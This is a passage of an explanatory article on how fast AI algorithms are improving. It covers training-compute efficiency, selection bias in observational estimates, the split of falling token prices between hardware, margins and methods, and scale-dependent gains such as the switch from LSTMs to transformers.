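| *k* from the Llama models, rate from the models with the best methods (highest *b*) | 9× | 3–40× |
| *k* from all models together, rate from the most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

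The 2.7× estimate is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the estimate counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. Direct comparisons between models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year.

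The 6× estimate is therefore a rough central value. The earlier language-model study found a lower rate, about 2.7× a year, but the two studies measure different abilities and both estimates have wide ranges, so the difference doesn't show that progress has sped up.

### When better laboratories use more compute

All these fits have to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the 2024 language-model study may have failed to do so. In the study's equation, all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and laboratories decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

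An invented example shows how much this can distort the estimate. Suppose each doubling of effective compute adds one point to a model's score, and better methods double everyone's effective compute each year. A large laboratory uses 16 times as much compute as a small one, and both quadruple their compute between the first year and the second. The last three columns give the scores under different assumptions about the large laboratory's methods.

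| | Compute | Equally good | 4× better | 4× worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, small laboratory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 1, large laboratory | 16 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Year 2, small laboratory | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Year 2, large laboratory | 64 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

If the two laboratories' methods are equally good, the one with 16 times as much compute, or four doublings, scores four points higher in each year. An analyst correctly concludes that each doubling is worth one point. Between the years, each laboratory quadruples its compute and gains three points, two of which come from the added compute. The remaining point is worth one doubling, so the analyst finds the true rate of algorithmic progress, 2× a year.

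If the large laboratory has better methods, compute looks more effective than it is. Four doublings of compute seem to add six points, or 1.5 each, so the quadrupling of compute between the years accounts for all three points gained, and the analyst finds no algorithmic progress. If the large laboratory has worse methods, each doubling seems to add only half a point, so the quadrupling accounts for just one of the three points. Producing the other two would take four more doublings, so the analyst finds algorithmic progress of 16× a year.

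In each case the analyst's equation fits all four scores perfectly, so a good fit, like the 91% in the 2024 study, does not show that an estimate is free of this error.

Whitfill derives the size of the bias for a simplified model in which only data limits performance. In logarithms, it is

$$\text{estimated rate} - \text{true rate} = -(r + s)\,\frac{c}{v + c}$$

Here *r* is the true rate of algorithmic progress, *s* is the growth rate of the datasets, *v* is the variation in dataset size around its trend, and *c* is the covariance between dataset size and the quality of a laboratory's methods. The bias grows with *s*, so even a modest correlation can distort the estimate in a field where datasets grow quickly.

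The sign of *c* is hard to know. Laboratories with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make the estimated rate of progress too low. But a laboratory with better methods may need less data to beat its rivals and so stop scaling sooner, which would make the estimate too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. He warns that the exact numbers depend on his assumption about how much methods vary between laboratories.

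Whitfill also gives a reason to think the estimated rate of progress may be too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, the data exponent is about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the date term divided by the exponent, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 cuts the rate to about a ninth. He calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had also noticed the gap, and thought it might arise because most of their models fall in a range of compute where the two scaling laws have similar slopes.

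A ninefold error would reverse the comparison with hardware, because the halving time would be over six years, while operations per dollar double in less than three years at 1.3× a year. The retraining experiments make such a large error unlikely. They give a halving time of 16 months for ImageNet and about 17 months for small language models with the training data held fixed. Selection bias can't affect these results in the same way, because the experimenters chose the networks and ran them. The results are compatible with the 2024 estimate overstating the rate of progress by about a factor of two, but that gap may mostly reflect better training data, which the experiments exclude.

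*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by estimating the benefit of compute within families of models that share a recipe. Its regression on compute and date, which doesn't make the estimate within families, gives 20× instead of 6×. Like Whitfill's clue, this difference suggests that progress is overstated, but it is weak evidence because the Llama 3.1 models alone also give 20×.

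Whitfill prefers to address this problem with experiments that assign compute or methods at random. If that isn't possible, an analyst could look for something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses without affecting its methods, as a delayed chip delivery might.

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, Ho agreed that his assumption of equal methods was clearly false and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also reported that Whitfill had found a bug in the 2024 study's code, though fixing it changed little. With updated data, the study's 95% interval widened from the equivalent of 1.8× to 6.3× a year to between 1.5× and 64×.

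Ho still thinks that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls several times a year, partly because different approaches are all consistent with such fast rates. However, most of these approaches rely on similar public records, so they could share the same error. His comparison of two models is easier to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Ho estimates that this corresponds to progress of 2× to 5× a year.

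### What public records leave out

The largest gap is post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Developers use it to make models follow instructions and, more recently, reason through problems before answering. The 2024 study deliberately excluded it. Later studies capture some of its benefits because they use benchmark scores from finished models, but developers publish too little about the compute it uses for anyone to calculate a reliable trend.

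Leaving out post-training can bias an estimate in either direction. A study of text prediction misses any progress in post-training methods. A study of benchmark scores includes the benefit of those methods but may not count all the compute they use, so it can credit algorithms with gains that came from longer training. This matters more as developers shift compute to post-training. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's page *AI software progress*.

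The few available figures for post-training are rough. Ho's review cites a 2023 study that estimated gains of 5× to 30× from individual techniques in most cases, and a 2025 estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic has given a rate of 3× a year, but called it informal and did not explain its reasoning.

Reasoning models also complicate these estimates because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Part of their higher score comes from this extra inference compute, which records of training compute don't include. A model can therefore appear to need less training compute for a given score partly because it uses more compute to answer.

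Developers have not disclosed the training compute for many leading models. Analysts either drop these models or estimate the compute from the hardware and the length of the training run. If the most secretive laboratories also have the best methods, dropping their models makes progress look slower than it is.

The records also usually omit the compute of other models that helped with training. DistilBERT, a distilled version of the language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with only 3% of the compute. The apparent saving of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, and including them only lowers its estimate of algorithmic progress from 6× to 5× a year. But developers often don't say whether they used distillation or how much of the training text came from other models.

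Finally, developers may train their models to do well on popular tests without improving them as much elsewhere. The study checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results the leading laboratories publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models did better on the published ones by 0.12 capability units, or two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ho thinks this problem should make people slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress.

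### Ho's best guess

Ho estimates that the current rate is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute, including post-training. He admits that his numbers might change from day to day. His estimate is higher than the central estimates of most of the studies he reviewed. One exception is a 2025 study that measures how fast later models catch up with a given capability, which has a median of 16×.

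Ho is also uneasy about what a rate of 10× a year implies. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier. Their designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. He suspects that better training data accounts for much of it, and that some methods save more compute in larger training runs, but he is not sure these explanations are enough.

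If hardware improves 1.3× a year and algorithms improve 10×, algorithms would account for 90% of the fall in the cost of training to a fixed capability. The ends of Ho's interval, 2× and 50× a year, give 73% and 94%. The share varies much less than the rate because even 2× a year is much faster than hardware improves. A cost forecast, however, depends on the rate itself, and over three years 2× a year compounds to 8× and 50× a year to 125,000×.

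## Splitting the falling price of running a model

Developers often keep their training compute secret but publish what they charge customers per million tokens, so the public record is better for inference costs than for training costs. But a price can fall because chips improve, because models need less computation, or because sellers accept smaller profits. *The Price of Progress*, which Gundlach and three colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, tries to separate these causes.

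### From token prices to a yearly rate

The researchers first calculated what it cost to run each model through a benchmark. They took token prices for April 2024 to October 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. For example, a run that takes 100,000 tokens of questions at $1 per million and 2 million tokens of answers at $4 per million costs $8.10. Where several companies sold the same model, the researchers used the lowest price.

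They did this for GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for SWE-bench Verified, has 21 prices for 19 models. They then fitted the equation

$$\ln(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta_2 t$$

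where *p* is the model's score and *t* is the date in years. The first slope, β₁, captures how much more a better score costs at any one time. The second, β₂, captures how the cost of the same score changes from year to year. A β₂ of −1.67, for example, means that the cost falls by a factor of *e*<sup>1.67</sup>, or 5.3, each year.

The main fits include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, because a buyer who cares only about those two things would ignore the rest. A separate fit covers open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips.

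| Benchmark | Models | Prices in the fit | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 35 | 4.6× | 2.2–9.6× |
| Mock AIME | All | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| Mock AIME | Open-weight | 30 | 4.7× | 1.9–11.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 13 | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× |

The researchers summarize the results for all models as a fall of 5 to 10× a year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified is so wide that it includes rising costs, and Epoch AI had tested too few open-weight models on it to fit them separately. The other intervals are probably too narrow, because the equation treats every price as independent even though a model whose price changed several times appears several times.

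The last step is to divide the open-weight rates by the yearly improvement in hardware. This leaves 3.22× for GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and 3.28× for the mock AIME, with an interval of 1.36 to 7.89. The estimate that algorithmic progress makes inference about 3× cheaper a year comes from these two figures.

The division contains a small error. The researchers took their hardware rate from Rahman's series for Epoch AI, in which performance per dollar rises about 30% a year, but they treated this as a 30% fall in cost, which would mean 43% more performance per dollar (1 ÷ 0.7). Dividing by 1.3 instead of 1.43 raises the two results to 3.5× and 3.6×. The correction is minor compared with the width of the intervals.

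### The share of each cause

If the open-weight rate excludes changes in profit margins, the gap between it and the rate for all models measures their effect. With the corrected hardware figure, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond splits into

$$5.3 \approx 1.16 \times 1.3 \times 3.5$$

for margins, hardware and algorithms. The mock AIME gives 11.7 ≈ 2.5 × 1.3 × 3.6. On a log scale, the shares are:

| | Margins | Hardware | Algorithms |
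|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9% | 16% | 76% |
| Mock AIME | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The margin share is the least reliable. It differs fourfold between the two benchmarks, and on each, the intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap so much that the true share could be zero. The gap between all models and open-weight models could also arise because developers of closed models improved their methods faster than developers of open ones.

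The researchers assume that this did not happen, because open-weight models lag the best closed ones by a few months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) offers some support, reporting that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less. But a constant lag in scores doesn't guarantee that costs fall at the same rate. The best sign of a margin effect is that prices dropped suddenly for closed models that score 40 to 60% on GPQA Diamond, but not for open-weight models in the same range.

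The split also depends heavily on how well the models score. When the researchers grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 1.7× a year in the lowest group and 31× in the highest. Hardware growth of 1.3× a year accounts for about half of the decline in the lowest group and 8% in the highest. The researchers suggest that developers of stronger models made more use of distillation and of mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token. The 3× a year figure averages these very different rates, so it may not describe any particular level of capability well.

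### Which hardware trend to divide by

Rahman's series covers many years of leading chips, but the prices cover only 18 months. Growth in Epoch AI's sales-weighted series jumped from 6% a year before mid-2024 to about 100% a year afterwards. The next table divides the open-weight rate on GPQA Diamond, 4.6× a year, by different hardware rates.

| Hardware rate | Yearly gain | Left for algorithms | Algorithmic share |
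|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2023 to mid-2024 | 1.06× | 4.3× | 96% |
| Rahman's long-run trend | 1.3× | 3.5× | 83% |
| Rate used in *The Price of Progress* | 1.43× | 3.2× | 77% |
| Chips sold from 2023 to 2025 | 1.49× | 3.1× | 74% |
| Chips sold from mid-2024 | 2× | 2.3× | 55% |

Most of the price data come from the period of doubling, which favours the last row. But the series counts chips when they are sold, and the companies that serve models were still running many older ones. These companies' true hardware gain was probably between 1.3× and 2× a year, which leaves 2.3× to 3.5× for everything else.

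All these rates are based on peak arithmetic speed. Dividing by the much slower trend in memory bandwidth instead would attribute more of the price fall to algorithms. Epoch AI's finding that capacity for running agents has grown faster than raw computing capacity suggests that algorithms account for less of it, but that finding comes from 2026, so it can't be used to correct the earlier figures directly.

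The price data end in October 2025, just before chip rental prices began to rise. An analysis of 2026 might have to divide the fall in token prices by a hardware factor below 1, so even a modest fall would imply substantial savings from sources other than hardware.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the 3.22× figure, with its interval of 1.54 to 6.75, as one of four estimates of progress in efficiency and gives it half the weight. The central value is reasonable, but the interval is too narrow for this purpose because it includes only the uncertainty in the price trend, as if the hardware rate were known exactly. If prices fell 2.2× a year, the low end of their interval, while hardware improved 2× a year, algorithms would account for only 1.1× a year.

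### What else is in the remaining factor

What remains after dividing out hardware includes every other cause of lower prices, some of which don't reduce the number of operations. One example is batching, in which a chip serves many users at once. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found that a data-centre chip gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy when it handled 64 questions at a time instead of one. Sellers were already batching requests in 2024, so their remaining gain was much smaller. But a seller that moved to larger batches could still have cut its prices substantially without changing the model, though its replies would usually have been slower.

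Compression, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, is another. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each step down in precision cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Compression may also cause a mismatch between the scores and prices in *The Price of Progress*. The scores come from Epoch AI's tests, while the prices come from the cheapest seller, which may run a more heavily compressed version that would score lower.

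Sellers of open-weight models have profit margins too. Suppose their typical gross margin fell from 50% to 20% over the 18 months as more companies entered the market. Prices would fall 1.6-fold, or 1.37× a year, with no change in costs, and the 3.5× left for algorithms would shrink to 2.6×. A seller that charges less than its costs to win customers has an even larger effect, because the data include only the lowest price for each model. The researchers excluded prices of zero as promotions, but they could not identify sellers whose prices were above zero but below their costs.

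It is unclear how much sellers' profit margins changed. a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) wrote in November 2024 that competition to host open models had reduced profits and lowered prices. Epoch AI considered the same explanation for its own price data and found no clear evidence for it. Neither view can be confirmed without the sellers' accounts.

A more serious problem is that the result depends heavily on leaving out models that an earlier model had beaten. With all 72 prices for open-weight models included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year. That is slower than hardware improved, which, taken literally, would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. On the mock AIME, the rate dropped from 4.7× to 2.7× a year, which still leaves about 2× after accounting for hardware improvements.

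The researchers attribute this to many developers aiming for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as faster replies or other skills. This is plausible, but selecting the lowest-cost models also makes the measured price fall faster. If methods never improved and companies kept releasing models whose costs varied at random, the lowest cost so far would still fall over time, because each release would be another chance to beat the record. Chance also affects the scores. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond results at about 3 percentage points, so some models look like good value partly through luck.

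The restricted fit is still the right one for a buyer who can switch to the cheapest suitable model, since that buyer saves money whatever caused the saving. It is weaker evidence about how quickly methods improve in general, because the 3× describes the best-value models of 2024 and 2025, and the typical open-weight model improved much more slowly.

### The energy comparison

*The Price of Progress* compares its result with an experiment by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who avoided the problem of margins by measuring energy use directly. They tested language models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation, using about a million questions. Their main measure was accuracy per watt, the share of questions a model answers well divided by the chip's average power draw. Accuracy per watt for the best small model and chip of each year rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. They attributed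 a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips.

The 3.1 looks like a close match for the 3× from prices, but it covers two years. The yearly equivalent is about 1.8×.

The two figures also measure different things. The share of questions answered well rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. The model factor is this increase in accuracy, so it does not show that any fixed level of accuracy came to need less energy. It also cannot keep growing at this pace, because going from 71.3% to a perfect score would add only another factor of 1.4. A price study measures how much less it costs to reach the old score. Doing the same for energy would require running an old and a new model with equal scores on the same chip and comparing the energy each uses per question.

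The experiment is more useful for showing how much the split depends on the unit. A watt measures the rate of energy use, so accuracy per watt doesn't reflect how quickly a chip finishes. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted total energy per question instead, the gain rose to 18-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from chips. The hardware share, on a log scale, rose from 32% to 61%. Energy per question is closer to what an operator pays for, since a chip that finishes sooner can start on the next question.

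The hardware factors may be too high for a two-year period because the chip used to represent 2023, Nvidia's Quadro RTX 6000, has a data sheet from March 2019. The comparison therefore probably includes several earlier years of progress.

### Why prices per token fell faster

Much larger figures for falling inference prices are in circulation. Most come from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), an analysis by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI. It found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell by 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×.

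Cottier and colleagues took every record-setting score on six benchmarks. For each score, they listed each model that reached it at a new lowest price, then fitted a line to the logarithm of those prices. GPT-4, for instance, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. The price of matching GPT-4's score had fallen 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27× a year. The fitted line gives 40× a year.

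Prices per token can be misleading when models use different numbers of tokens. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but generates six times as many tokens, the cost of a task falls only 1.7-fold. *The Price of Progress* gives this as one reason for its lower estimates, but it probably explains little of the gap. Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models, which generate the most tokens, and compared six of their trends with the cost of complete benchmark runs. Costs per run fell at similar rates to prices per token. The largest discrepancy was between 200× a year per run and 400× per token.

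A second explanation in *The Price of Progress* is that its data start later, in April 2024, and so miss the steep declines of a new technology's first years. But when Cottier and colleagues dropped all models from before January 2024, their median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200× a year. The later start could explain the gap only if price declines slowed sharply after early 2025, when the data from Cottier and colleagues end.

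The remaining explanation, the number of models in each fit, is more convincing. *The Price of Progress* uses 53 prices to fit one trend for GPQA Diamond, while each trend in the Epoch AI analysis uses four to nine. The fastest trend, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, uses four models released over seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $2.19 in the first four months and then to $0.12 with a single release, Phi 4. Converting seven months to a yearly rate magnifies the effect of that one model. Each trend also starts from a model that had just set a record, and such models are usually expensive because they have no competitors at that level.

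Prices fall much more slowly when something other than performance is held constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) grouped models by market tier and found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is equivalent to 1.9× and 1.6× a year. Today's economy models are far more capable than those of a few years ago, so buyers in that tier have received much of the progress as better answers instead of lower prices. These figures therefore can't be compared with the cost of a fixed capability.

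### Cheaper answers from more expensive training

Inference prices have fallen partly because developers have moved some of the cost to training. Under the scaling law introduced earlier, a developer can make the network smaller and offset the added error with more training data. The smaller network needs fewer operations to generate each token.

The table gives an invented example in which the errors due to limited model size and limited data start out equal and both exponents are 0.35. Every row has the same loss.

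| Parameters | Training data | Training compute | Inference compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1× | 1 |
| ½ | 2.5× | 1.25× | ½ |
| ¼ | 16× | 4.1× | ¼ |
| ⅕ | 57× | 11× | ⅕ |

The first halving is a bargain, costing only 25% more training compute. Further reductions quickly become expensive, and below about a seventh of the original size no amount of data would be enough. (Distillation can reach smaller sizes, but the larger model that serves as the teacher must be trained first.)

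Suppose training the original model costs $10 million and running it for all its users costs $40 million. At half the size, training costs $12.5 million and running costs $20 million. The price per token could fall by half, but the total falls only 35%, from $50 million to $32.5 million. At a quarter of the size, the price could fall by three quarters, but the total would be $51 million, slightly more than for the original model. A study of inference prices would count that price drop as a fourfold algorithmic gain, although the developer used no new method and saved no money.

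Each answer takes fewer operations, so the gain is real for inference alone, but it is not a gain in the total cost of providing the capability, which includes training. Open-weight prices are especially incomplete because a company that hosts such a model usually pays nothing towards its training. The separate fit to these prices, which was meant to remove profit margins, therefore also leaves out most of the training cost.

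Developers have clearly made this exchange. a16z says inference has become cheaper partly because models are trained on far more tokens than the older scaling laws recommended. How much of the 3× a year this explains is unknown, because price data don't include training compute and developers disclose too little about it.

### Why the best scores cost more each year

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by 3 to 18× a year, depending on the benchmark. This is compatible with falling prices, which are measured at a fixed score, because the record score kept rising.

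If the cost of reaching a fixed score falls 5× in a year while the cost of a record-setting run rises 5×, the new record would have cost 25 times as much as the old one at the old prices. Customers now pay a fifth as much for last year's best performance, but staying with the best available costs them five times as much because stronger models tend to be larger and write much longer chains of reasoning.

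The range of 3 to 18× is rough because it rests on only seven record-holding models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. For the five AIME models, a fit of scores to both date and price even implied that spending more lowered the score, which suggests that the sample is too small to separate the effects of date and price. Across all models, not just record holders, the cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or rose. On SWE-bench Verified it rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, and testing some models cost thousands of dollars.

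Part of the apparent progress on benchmarks comes from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, record scores rose 48% faster, measured in log-odds, than the price-adjusted scores of the best-value models. This suggests that roughly a third of the progress at the frontier was associated with higher inference costs. The difference was smaller on SWE-bench Verified (12%) and the mock AIME (14%).

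The researchers also found that the best GPQA Diamond score available below a fixed price was no longer improving much by the end of their data. If that trend holds, the 5.3× yearly fall in cost on the same benchmark can't continue, at least near the highest scores a given budget can buy, because a higher score would eventually become cheap enough to fit the budget.

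## Choosing the reference algorithm and the scale

Some methods save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs, but most estimates so far ignore this. An analyst can then find rapid algorithmic progress or none at all in the same series of models, depending on which older method they compare the models with.

### How a gain can grow with compute

Suppose the removable part of a model's loss falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of training compute *C*. With the old method it equals *aC*<sup>−α</sup>, and with the new one *bC*<sup>−β</sup>. The exponents α and β set how quickly each method benefits from more compute. The new method matches an old run of size *C* when its own compute, *C*′, satisfies

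$$b\,C'^{-\beta} = a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C' = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Dividing *C* by *C*′ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks, and in a large enough run the new method does worse than the old one.

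This formula starts from the old run. A developer who has already trained a model with the new method would rather know how much compute the old method would have needed, which is the same calculation in reverse:

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C'^{\,\beta/\alpha-1}$$

The two versions describe the same pair of curves but can give very different numbers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fitted such curves to small language models of several designs, including a transformer close to the 2017 original and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design for language before the transformer. The fitted values are *a* = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and *b* = 74.9 and β = 0.089 for the early transformer. At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the transformer's gain is about 230× if the LSTM uses that much compute and about 1,400× if the transformer does.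 Anyone quoting a gain should therefore say which model used the stated compute.

The next table uses the second version. The published exponents are rounded, so the figures are approximate.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6× |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 29× |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 130× |
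| 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,400× |

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute roughly doubles its gain over the LSTM, although neither method has changed.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and six co-authors, whose study appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from past models. They take that gain to cover 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system at a time. They swapped an older component into a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

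Moving the normalization step from the end of each layer to its beginning gave the largest single gain, 1.87×. A newer optimizer, AdamW, gave 1.67× over plain gradient descent. A newer way to encode each token's position gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17×. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from the LSTM to the early transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7×, but when the researchers compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9×. Within the transformer family, four newer components together gave 1.33× instead of the predicted 3.55×.

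The researchers suspect that an old component performs worse in a modern network than it did in networks of its own time, because the other parts no longer suit it. Each ablation would then exaggerate what its component contributed. Adding up the gains that papers report for individual techniques could mislead in the same way, since most of those papers also test one change at a time. The combined figures are also rough. Reading them off individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes 7.9× to 5.9× and 1.33× to 2.7×.

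The researchers took estimates of three further gains from other studies because small experiments can't measure them well: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76×, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

### Rebuilding the total at 2023 scale

To see whether scale could explain the gap, the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. The exponent describing how fast the loss fell with compute was 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so six years of refinements had hardly changed it. The LSTM's exponent was clearly lower, at 0.067.

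They found one other change whose value depends heavily on scale, a new rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more data. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times more compute would use about 5.4 times more parameters but only 1.9 times more data. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as "Chinchilla" scaling after the model that demonstrated it, the developer would use about 2.8 times more parameters and 3.5 times more data. The two rules perform about equally well at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the study's estimate of the compute budget in 2023, the newer rule gives a compute saving of 3.7×. Extending the same formula to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP gives a saving of more than 100×.

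The reconstruction for 2023 has three factors:

- 352× for the switch from LSTMs to transformers that followed the 2020 rule
- 3.7× for the switch to the 2022 rule
- 2.6× for innovations whose gain does not depend on scale

Apart from rounding, these multiply to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the switch to transformers alone for 72%. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, which the researchers suggest may come from better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations.

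Earlier versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounted for a larger total. The abstract on ICML's website still gives 6,930×, with close to 90% of it scale-dependent, while the 3,360× figure comes from the November 2026 revision. The revision halved the total but hardly changed the scale-dependent share, which suggests that the share deserves more confidence than the total.

### Small runs and the comparison with hardware

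At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the study finds an algorithmic gain of perhaps 20×, which is less than the 32× it attributes to ten years of Moore's Law.

That result is less certain than it looks. The 20× algorithmic gain covers eleven years. At the measured rate of 1.3× a year, hardware gets 18 times cheaper in that time, slightly less than the gain from algorithms. The 20× also seems to omit the separate allowances for datasets and tokenizers, which would raise it to nearly 100×. The difference involves very little money, because 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP costs about a cent at October 2025 rental prices. Still, a small developer may have gained much less from the past decade's methods than a large one.

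A more relevant size is 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) used figures from an earlier version of the study to compare progress at that fixed size with progress across training runs that grew at their actual rate. From 2017 to 2025, the gain was 155× at the fixed size and 21,400× with growing runs, or halving times of about 13 and 7 months. But nearly all of the 155× came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The scale-independent changes in the revised study add only 2.6×. Spread over 2017 to 2023, that is less than 1.2× a year, which is slower than hardware progress.

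### One series of models, two rates of progress

Suppose developers adopt a mixture-of-experts transformer and keep the same recipe while increasing compute every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the gain of these models over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, but their gain over dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at 2×.

The 63% comes entirely from bigger runs. In the formula for the early transformer, the gain over the LSTM grows with the new run's compute raised to the power 0.33. If compute grows fourfold a year, the gain is multiplied by 4<sup>0.33</sup>, or about 1.6, each year, even if nobody invents a better algorithm.

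The 0% figure is the right one for judging whether a fixed capability is getting cheaper. The recipe needs as many operations to reach a given loss in the fifth year as in the first, so only hardware lowers the cost. An analyst who combined the 63% figure with hardware growth of 1.3× a year would credit algorithms with 65% of the fall in cost, when their true share was zero. The LSTM comparison instead estimates how much more the newest model would have cost if nobody had discovered the transformer.

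*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the 8-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues is mostly an artefact of this kind. A commenter on the post objects that the group's records include many transformers trained with similar compute in different years, so the fitted equation should have shown no progress if the later ones were no better. That is right in principle, but the equation gives all models the same exponents, from the LSTMs of 2012 to the transformers of 2023, and compute rose almost in step with the date. In a fit to such data, a steeper curve can easily show up as steady progress, so the records probably can't show how much of the measured rate is real.

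The 0% figure also has a weakness, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts gives a 2× gain at every scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) trained over 300 models and found a mixture-of-experts design more than 7 times as efficient as its dense equivalent. Forethought places that result at about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and cites another study that found 20× at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. The two estimates disagree badly, but in both the advantage grows with compute, so growth measured against dense transformers would be above zero too. Using 7× instead of 2× would also raise the reconstructed total from 3,360× to nearly 12,000×, but this would be hard to justify for a history that ends in 2023, since the better designs came later.

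### Doubts about the extrapolation

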